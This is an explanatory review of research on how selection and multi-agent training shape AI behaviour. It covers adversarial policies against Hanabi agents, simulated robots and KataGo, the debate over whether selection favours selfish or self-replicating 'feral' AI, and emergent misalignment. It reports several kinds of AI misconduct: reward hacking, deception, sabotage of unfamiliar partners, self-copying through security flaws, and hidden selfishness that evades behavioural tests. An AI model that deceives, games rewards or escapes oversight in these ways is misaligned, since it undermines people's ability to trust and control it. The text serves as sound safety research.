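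Assortative matching requires measuring how cooperative each agent is and arranging the games accordingly. An alternative was to give all the players in a game the same intrinsic-reward network and select that network by the group's results, while selecting the rest of each agent by that agent's own results. This worked about as well as assortative matching. The agents' behaviour could remain competitive while group selection shaped their intrinsic rewards.

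### Generosity passed between generations

Language-model agents can also inherit strategies from earlier agents. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round the agents form random pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round.

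At the end of each generation, the better-performing half of the agents survives, and new agents write their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage, so Vallinder and Hughes ran each game twice, with the order swapped the second time, and averaged the scores.

Generosity is a disadvantage under this rule because an agent that gives away 5 units hands a competitor 10. If every agent were generous, the whole population would be richer, but that alone wouldn't help any particular agent reach the top half. A generous strategy can still spread if donors give more to generous recipients, and donors did receive information about each recipient's reputation.

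Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did not increase reliably with Gemini 1.5, and it decreased with GPT-4o. The same selection rule can therefore increase or decrease cooperation, depending on the model.

The study had no neutral condition, such as one in which a random half survived, so it cannot rule out mutation bias. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could have adapted by reasoning about the incentive. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of selection, rewriting and reasoning.

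### Selection among programs that can read each other

Reputation depends on past behaviour, but an agent could also inspect the rule its partner will follow. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing a move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents write such programs for ten rounds of play, then revise them after seeing the opponent's code and the results. They repeated this over ten meetings, with ten independent runs, and used the language model Kimi-K2 for every agent.

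Prompts created three types of agent. Payoff maximisers tried to score as highly as possible. Cooperative agents also had instructions not to deceive or exploit opponents, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead opponents when this helped.

The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain 1 point for each coin of their own colour they collect. If one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points.

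Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recorded the average payoff of each type against every other and used the replicator equation to calculate which types would spread:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

These were the results:

| Type | Coin Game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximisers | Take over the population | Not one of the reported stable types |
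| Cooperative agents | Die out | Can form a stable population |
| Deceptive agents | Die out | Can form a stable population |

Two types of agent can both be stable when the outcome depends on which is more common at the start. Suppose cooperative agents score 30 against their own type and 22 against deceptive agents, while deceptive agents score 28 against cooperative agents and 24 against their own type. With these invented payoffs, whichever type makes up more than half the population spreads.

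Deceptive agents were the only type that regularly wrote misleading programs, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Opponents could read the deceptive agents' code, which may have limited those agents' success, but the experiment had no version with hidden code and so cannot show how much this mattered. Payoff maximisers succeeded in the Coin Game, but they also tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' programs, so their success doesn't show that honesty won.

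The equation calculated what would happen if agents with those average payoffs left copies in proportion to their success. The types stayed fixed, and no population of language models evolved. Small errors in the payoffs could shift the boundary between stable outcomes. The equation also leaves out selection for spite.

### Why a lineage may hedge when an individual should not

Individuals and copies also differ when every copy faces the same uncertain event. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task action in 80 per cent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 per cent. Within a generation, the rewarded action is the same for every copy. A copy that chooses the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of new copies, and one that chooses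 the other action leaves none.

An individual copy has the best chance of success if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. Such a lineage has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten generations.

If a fraction f of the copies choose the task, and each successful copy leaves m new ones, the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is

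m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2

This is largest when f is 0.8. With two new copies for each success, the figures are:

| Share choosing the task | Chance that an individual copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Eventual extinction |

Raising the share from 80 to 99 per cent improves each copy's chances but makes the lineage shrink instead of grow. Choosing any mixture other than the best one reduces growth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

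The exact 80/20 result assumes that all copies face the same rewarded action, that the wrong action leaves no copies, and that the population divides exactly in the chosen proportions. If each copy faced its own independent draw, a large lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. Always choosing the task would also be fastest if the copies shared the event but a wrong choice left one copy and a right choice left two.

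The model therefore applies best to failures that could remove every copy at once, for example if a regulator withdrew a model after one serious violation. It poorly describes a market in which a mistake loses one customer. Even in generations that reward conduct, 80 per cent of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage choose the task action, so hedging is not the same as good conduct. The best policy avoids the task action entirely in a given situation only if the environment never rewards it there.

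### What task-only training does to learned conduct

Brennan and colleagues then ask how an agent could learn the right mixture. Their agent counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in each situation and chooses actions in similar proportions. They call this socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgements. Giving task and conduct fixed weights instead fails when the stakes rise, because a sufficiently valuable task outweighs the rule.

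Later training in an environment that rewards only the task can undo socialisation. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and the environment rewarded conduct 90 times. Ignoring any initial assumptions, it now chooses the task 10 per cent of the time. After n further experiences that reward only the task, this rises to

(10 + n) / (100 + n)

The table compares this agent with one that has ten times as much experience and one that remembers only its latest 100 experiences:

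| Later task-only experiences | 100 earlier experiences | 1,000 earlier experiences | Memory of the latest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| 80 | 50% | 17% | 82% |
| 800 | 90% | 50% | 100% |

The agent with ten times the experience takes ten times as long to reach 50 per cent. But violations become more common well before that point, so a test that records only the agent's usual action would miss the early increase. If the agent's memory is limited, extra experience before the change gives no lasting protection.

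A built-in prohibition resists this kind of training, but it also prevents the agent from adapting if the rule is wrong. Brennan and colleagues suggest that prohibition is more suitable when one violation could end a deployment and designers can confidently specify the right conduct.

Their experiments suggest that memory and the training target also matter in small neural networks. They caution that this does not establish the same mechanism in deployed language models, whose parameters are not simple counters of past rewards. Testing for it would mean training copies of a language model on conduct for different lengths of time, then giving each copy the same task-only training and measuring conduct violations throughout.

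### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between AI systems will eventually favour selfish ones. AI systems vary, developers retain and copy some of their features, and some systems spread more than others. These are the standard conditions for natural selection, which often produces selfish behaviour in biology.

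Hendrycks expects competing companies and armed forces to hand over more decisions to AI and choose the agents that get the best results. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break the law, so it should usually do better. Over many generations, he argues, agents that deceive, seek power and preserve themselves would become the most influential.

The advantage from breaking rules depends on enforcement, as it does with false sales claims. Cooperation among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Copies of one model could help each other, as related robots did, and still ignore human interests. Hendrycks claims more broadly that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species.

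In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Their main example is domestication. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression, and they keep aggressive animals from breeding. Humans likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas across product lines, whereas biological evolution mostly accumulates small variations within separate lines of descent.

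They agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour dangerous selfishness if AI systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision. They also warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people can breed dogs or design weapons for aggression.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But they find the comparison with domestic animals less reassuring. Breeders select cattle for traits such as milk yield, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability. Users can also modify models whose parameters are public and select for traits that the original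 developer tried to remove.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that many human breeders are still breeders, and that their different preferences make convergence on a single selfish type less likely. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program, as Boudry and Friederich write in their own paper, has a narrow goal and no understanding of what it is or how people trained it. They expect developers to build advanced systems that have this understanding.

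A related objection to the domestication argument is that such a system might recognise the selection criteria and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish. For evolution to explain the selfishness, small increases would have to accumulate over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them. This is a fair reply to the claim that natural selection would create selfishness, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an unwanted goal could first arise through misgeneralisation and then survive selection by staying hidden.

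Human control also works only on traits that people can detect. Liang and colleagues controlled every step of their shopping assistants' training, yet false claims still spread. Buyers in the simulated shop rewarded these claims without wanting them, which counts against Boudry's view that the harms of such selection come from human intentions, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive. However, exaggerating a product's features is very different from seeking power or resisting shutdown, so this experiment supports only part of Hendrycks's argument.

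Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make a similar point about detection. Developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. For example, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security weaknesses. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

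Besides copying themselves, the systems would need heritable differences that affected which copies spread. Attempts to remove them could then make the problem worse, because the survivors would tend to be those hardest to remove, as with antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point. He expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, unless one system improves so quickly that defenders cannot respond.

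The two sides largely agree on prevention. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want absolute and centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI agents in the wild. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot yet measure when a system has moved from controlled breeding towards open evolution. They propose testing what a model can do and also assessing the whole system around it for its capacity to evolve.

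## Training with too narrow a set of partners and opponents

Agents that train only with one another can settle on habits that other agents don't share, such as the crewmates' silence in Sarkar and colleagues' version of Among Us. An agent that trains against only one kind of opponent can keep a weakness that none of those opponents exploits.

As with the shield-hoarding agents in the monster gridworld, training corrects a flaw only to the extent that the flaw lowers reward. Suppose a flaw loses the game whenever it is exposed, but only one training game in 10,000 exposes it. Correcting it would raise the agent's win rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is easily lost in the noise of training. If no co-player ever exposes the flaw, it doesn't lower reward in training at all, however disastrous it would be elsewhere.

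### Private conventions in Hanabi

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. Two agents from separate training runs will match on those levers only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play selects against it.

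Other-Play randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game during training, separately for each player. An agent then cannot rely on a habit such as "we both choose lever 4", because lever 4 may be a different lever for its partner. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured stacks in order for up to 25 points. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on limited hints about colour or rank. The game ends after three wrong plays. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them.

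The experimenters trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. They then compared each agent's score with its training partner and its scores with the other agents trained by the same method:

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
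| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 with the training partner, so these scores don't reveal the problem. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

The card-prediction task, in which agents also learned to predict whether a card was playable, helped more than Other-Play alone, even though it did not change the partners. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on what they actually knew about the cards. A narrow set of partners therefore leaves room for private conventions, but other features of the training also affect whether they form.

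Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in the random seed, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people. The two agents came from different projects, so differences other than Other-Play may have contributed to the gap.

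Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents still tended to hint a card's rank as a signal to play it. The experimenters had to add a reward bonus of 0.25 for each colour hint to get an agent that used colours instead.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) went further by first training an agent to read hints only for their literal content. In three-player Hanabi, this agent scored 20.5 when paired with itself and 20.4 with separately trained versions, compared with 24.0 and 17.4 for Other-Play. Giving up conventions lowered the score by about 3.5 points with familiar partners and raised it by about 3 with unfamiliar ones. With a bot that imitated human play, the gain was less than a point.

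Conventions are not a fault in themselves, since players can use them with strangers who have learned the same ones. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured how much players rely on conventions by calculating how often their plays should fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then subtracting the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for the literal-minded agent, 21.7 for one trained through four further levels of the same method, and 26.2 in human games from a website whose players publish and teach a common system. A large difference does not always indicate a convention, however, because a partner who simply hints playable cards also produces a large difference.

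Fukushima and Puphal also blocked agents from making plays that relied on particular conventions. Blocking one kind of play lowered the score only slightly, because its meaning partly moved to other situations. Blocking several kinds at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the reductions from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77. Removing one signal may therefore leave most of a private code intact.

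In the Hanabi failures, the mismatched agents coordinated less skilfully. Nothing in these results suggests that they had stopped trying to complete the stacks or were pursuing another goal.

### Following a partner the wrong way

A regularity in a partner's behaviour can also become an agent's goal. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world full of obstacles. The correct order changed randomly between episodes, and the agent gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. In some training episodes, a scripted expert visited the spheres in the correct order, then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the expert and remember the order, so it usually got it right on its first try.

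In the test, the experimenters replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order and stayed for the whole episode. The agent kept following it, collected one penalty after another, and scored far below an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to recognise that the partner was misleading it.

Training never rewarded the agent for following anyone. But because every partner was reliable, a policy that always followed the partner would have earned the same reward as one that followed only reliable partners. Checking a partner's advice might also have slowed the agent slightly. If checking reduced reward by 0.2 points per episode and following a bad partner reduced it by 10, checking would increase average reward only if more than 2 per cent of partners were bad, so training only with experts would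 select against checking.

Shah and colleagues classify the result as goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent competently pursued the wrong goal. It still navigated around obstacles and followed its partner closely, as it would if it were trying to imitate the partner. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a loss of skill, because its behaviour no longer fitted any goal.

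A low score therefore cannot distinguish the two. An experimenter needs to know which abilities survive in the new situation and whether another goal explains the behaviour better than confusion does. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little further tuning. By that standard, the most direct check would be to train the agent briefly with the anti-expert. If it soon learned to ignore the anti-expert and find the order for itself, it already had the ability.

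The cause of the habit is less clear, because the agent also had to predict the partner's relative position during training. This task did not reward following, but it may have made the partner's movements unusually prominent in what the network learned. Training a second agent without the prediction task, and a third with some unreliable partners, would separate the effect of the task from the effect of partner reliability.

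### When the random seed decides the goal

Training another agent in exactly the same way might also have produced a different habit. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 small agents in mazes to test this. Each agent trained alone, so co-players could not have influenced the results.

In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most agents preferred the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow things. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, as if they had learned to seek lines, while others still preferred the gem. The agents mostly remained competent in both tests, typically reaching an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for a random agent, so they differed in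 their goals.

The agents had probably not learned "yellow" or "line" as people understand them. They saw images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to detect the line through the green channel could also respond to a green line, while one that relied on the red channel would ignore it. The experimenters tested this explanation by having agents choose between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds. These choices explained a little over half of the variation in how often the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so the channel an agent relied on seems to be an important cause but not the only one.

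Only the random seed differed between the 100 training runs. The seed set both the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trained in, so the results don't show which mattered more. Some goals were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

The seed could therefore also explain a difference between one agent trained with a narrow population and another trained with a wide one. Shah and colleagues' partner-following result comes from a single agent, so it shows that such a goal can arise but not how often it does.

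The random seed can also determine which convention agents learn. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi, each with a different random starting point. Agents from runs that had settled on different conventions failed to coordinate with each other.

### Opponents that win by causing mistakes

In competitive games, an unfamiliar opponent may deliberately look for a weakness. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to do this against simulated robots. The robots, called victims, had trained in pairs against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary only to beat it, using less than 3 per cent as many time steps as the victim's training had taken.

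In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The best adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner by fixing what it saw of the blocker at a typical starting position:

| Runner | Games lost to a normal blocker | Games lost to the adversary |
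|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The runner did worse against a normal blocker when blinded, but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary lay in the same place whether or not the runner could see, and it could not physically stop a blind runner, so it must have beaten the sighted runner through what that runner saw.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the falls, because a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1 per cent of games. The adversary had found particular positions that disrupted the runner's control of its own body. Although the blind version showed that the runner could still run, this was a failure of skill, because falling over served no other recognisable goal.

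Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer deal with a normal blocker. A runner that trained against both did better, but it still lost 57 per cent of games to the normal blocker, up from 48 per cent. New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the original had.

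The new adversaries won differently, by lying down and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra training had protected the runner against being confused by what it saw, and that more such training might help. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports a more favourable result from retraining against adversaries generated another way, which made victims substantially more resilient to adversaries from several algorithms. The crucial test is whether a new adversary trained against the retrained victim can still win.

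### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially capable, so greater skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and searches possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

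The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the experimenters added a rule to prevent this, a new adversary learned a better attack, in which it lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best human players. The attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on good home equipment.

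The adversary lost to amateurs. If strength at Go could be ranked on a single scale, a player that beats a superhuman program should also beat an amateur, so the result shows that the adversary was exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

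KataGo lost through a lack of skill, as its own predictions help to show. It misjudged the position, typically estimating its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game and then lowering the estimate abruptly, often just one move before it lost the ring. If it had been pursuing some goal other than winning, its estimate could have fallen earlier while it carried on with the same plan.

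In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training the program to correct the weakness. They started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way, so that the flaw reduced KataGo's reward. This stopped the original adversary almost completely, but after further training the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the improved program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, attackers and defenders took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the experimenters replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. The table gives the win rates of cyclic attackers trained against each defended program:

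| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Visits used by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows differ in the amount of search and in how long the attackers trained, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The December 2023 program also lost 91 per cent of games at 512 visits to a new kind of attack, in which it needlessly gave away two stones.

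After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers in the series, but an attacker using a slightly different ring could still defeat it. People easily recognise these variations as the same trick. The defender had apparently learned to answer particular versions of the attack but not the general principle.

The defences made attacks harder. One attacker, trained from an early starting point against the final defender, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The original attack had been highly effective against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Defending against an attack that does not change also took little computing power. But attackers can keep training too, and their total training needed only a fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defender.

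Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which will not exploit it. The transformer also failed, so the convolutional network is an unlikely cause, but both learned through self-play. Tseng and colleagues did not train any version against a varied population from the start, so their experiments do not isolate self-play as the cause, and the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

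### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Go and Hanabi each test one kind of relationship. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, covers many, including competition, sharing, reciprocity and the division of labour. Researchers may train their agents in a game however they like, but without the co-players used in the test. The test then groups the trained agents with some of these unfamiliar co-players, which the designers trained in advance to behave in particular ways. The score counts only the rewards of the agents being tested.

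In some tests, most of the players are agents under test and a few strangers join them, so the agents may have to maintain a useful custom when newcomers arrive. In others, an agent under test joins a group of strangers and may have to fit in with a custom they have established.

The original release contained more than 80 such tests. Leibo and colleagues found weaknesses in standard training methods that did not show up in the agents' training scores, much as Hanabi agents could score 24 together and still be unable to play with strangers. Good results within a group are thus weak evidence that its members will do well elsewhere.

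The results are weaker evidence about which training population would be better, because the main comparison was between learning algorithms and reward schemes. An experiment to isolate the effect of the population would have to hold those fixed and vary only the number and variety of training partners. A high score also doesn't prove that an agent behaved well, because in a mixed-motive game an agent can earn more by exploiting cooperative strangers.

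### What a more varied population changes

Adding varied co-players changes which habits lose reward without changing the reward rule. If some partners had misled Shah and colleagues' agent during training, blindly following partners would have lost it reward. The agent's developers suggested this remedy, but Shah and colleagues did not test it. They tested variety in CoinRun, a game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to collect it anywhere in new levels. CoinRun has no learning co-players, so the result supports varied training in general but not its application to partners.

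Training an agent with more partners does not necessarily expose it to more conventions. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents to play Hanabi, but its members did not learn to play well with agents from outside it. They point out that the method would also fail in the lever game, where a whole population can agree on the same arbitrary lever.

A developer can instead reward agents for being different, for example with

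(score with its own partner) − λ × (score with other agents)

where λ sets the importance of being incompatible with others. This can backfire badly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents that learned to detect when they were playing with a stranger and then deliberately sabotaged the game. Their low scores with others made them look different, although they might still have been using similar conventions. The reward had selected for hostility to outsiders. Making games with partners and strangers look alike to the agent prevents this in Hanabi, where much of the game is hidden, but not in games where the agent can see everything.

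Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents against populations of opponents in two simple competitive environments. New adversaries could still beat these agents but needed more training to do so, and larger populations gave more protection. A variety of opponents may also help some skills more than others. In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, training against one opponent improved detection against a new one but did not improve concealment.

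League training gives some members of the population the job of finding weaknesses. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, which in 2019 ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players in the video game StarCraft II. The main agents had to beat the whole league, including past versions, while "exploiters" earned reward only for beating particular targets. Once an exploiter finds a flaw, the main agent loses reward for it, and old opponents remain in the league so that the agent does not forget how to beat them. AlphaStar's rank shows that the complete system played well against many unfamiliar people, but not how much the league contributed or how the program would fare against an adversary trained to defeat it.

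The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go resembled a very small league. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, and all nine rounds produced variants of one idea. Both Go studies suggest larger populations as a possible remedy, but neither tested them.

Automatic environment design applies the same principle to the setting of the game. A program generates training levels and favours those with high regret:

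regret = reward that a good policy could earn − reward that the agent earns

Since the best possible reward is usually unknown, some methods estimate it from a second agent's score on the same level. This steers training away from impossible levels, where both agents score low, and from levels the agent has already mastered. MAESTRO (2023), a version for two-player competitive games, chooses the level and the opponent together. It reported better results than several other training methods.

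For the partner-following agent, an episode with an anti-expert would have high regret, because an agent that ignored its partner could score much higher. But the generator could find such an episode only if its designers had let it change the partner. If it could only move the spheres and obstacles, every new level would still include a reliable expert, and following that expert would never lower the agent's score.

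## Whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks, larger models and deployed systems

Other tasks, larger models and deployed systems each need separate evidence that a behaviour carries over. A model that has learned to bluff in Werewolf will not necessarily mislead a customer. If a small model does mislead customers, a larger one might not, and neither result would predict the behaviour of a commercial product with filters and monitoring.

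Experiments with multi-agent training provide only limited evidence on whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks. The game-trained model of He et al. shifted from outright falsehoods to partial lies in ordinary dialogues, and bidders in the Bidding Arena used their revised instructions only on further contracts. The best-studied cases of bad behaviour spreading to unrelated tasks come from models trained alone.

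### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that started this line of research. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on Python tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. The standard test for this effect, called emergent misalignment, is to put eight open questions to the model, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and count the misaligned answers.

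In one control, Betley and colleagues trained models on data in which users asked for the insecure code for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in these models, which suggested that training on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment when the user had asked for it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. Their models learned reward hacking on coding tasks, earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The training resembled what the AI company Anthropic uses for its own models, with automatic checks deciding the reward. Because it reinforced behaviour the models had produced themselves, it was closer to the selection pressures in games and markets than training models to imitate examples chosen by experimenters is.

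Both experiments show that bad behaviour learned on one task can spread to others. Neither was multi-agent training, because no partner, opponent or audience affected the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about whether deception learned among other agents would also spread.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked specifically at dishonesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on good or bad answers in three subjects, then gave it a test that compares a model's reasoning with its final answer. An answer counted as deceptive if the model's reasoning matched what it believed but its final answer contradicted it. The untrained model was deceptive in 26.9 per cent of cases, and the trained versions scored as follows:

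| Subject of the training | Good answers | Subtly bad answers | Severely bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The versions trained on good answers control for the effect of fine-tuning, so the differences within a row isolate the effect of answer quality fairly well. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 180 items, so the 12-point difference for medical advice is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of two or three points could easily be.

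Another experiment in the same study more closely resembles selection by an audience. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between an assistant and two kinds of user, benign and biased, and trained the assistant on about 20,000 of them. The assistant became noticeably less honest in tests even when only 10 per cent of the users were biased.

Williams and colleagues' model misbehaved only with the users who rewarded it. Hu and colleagues' result suggests that such feedback can also have a more general effect. But the simulated users did not learn from the assistant, so the result provides little evidence about training in which agents adapt to one another.

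### Similarity to the training data

Misbehaviour does not spread evenly to all tasks. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could predict where it would appear before training began. They ran the original model on the training prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these activations and measured how far each test prompt was from the average:

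distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples, then had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 12 combinations of training data and model, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, and 822 test prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

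The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the models before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the harmful training caused nearly all of the pattern.

The correlation of −0.73 may overstate how well distance predicts the score of a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. They also reported the network layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The automated judge was imprecise too, as its scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers.

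Distance could also stand in for how open-ended a prompt is. Open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, and they tended to be closer to the training data in three of the four datasets. This did not apply to the insecure code dataset, where distance still predicted the spread.

A second experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect because Li and colleagues changed the training data themselves. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as answers to requests for advice, keeping the content the same. Training on the code versions produced on average 52.5 per cent less misalignment than training on the advice versions. The standard test questions look much more like requests for advice than like code.

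Researchers disagree about what carries over from narrow training to other tasks. One view is that the training activates a general trait, such as a malicious persona, which then affects everything the model does. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that support this view. In one, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of internal features in GPT-4o were enough to produce or suppress the misbehaviour.

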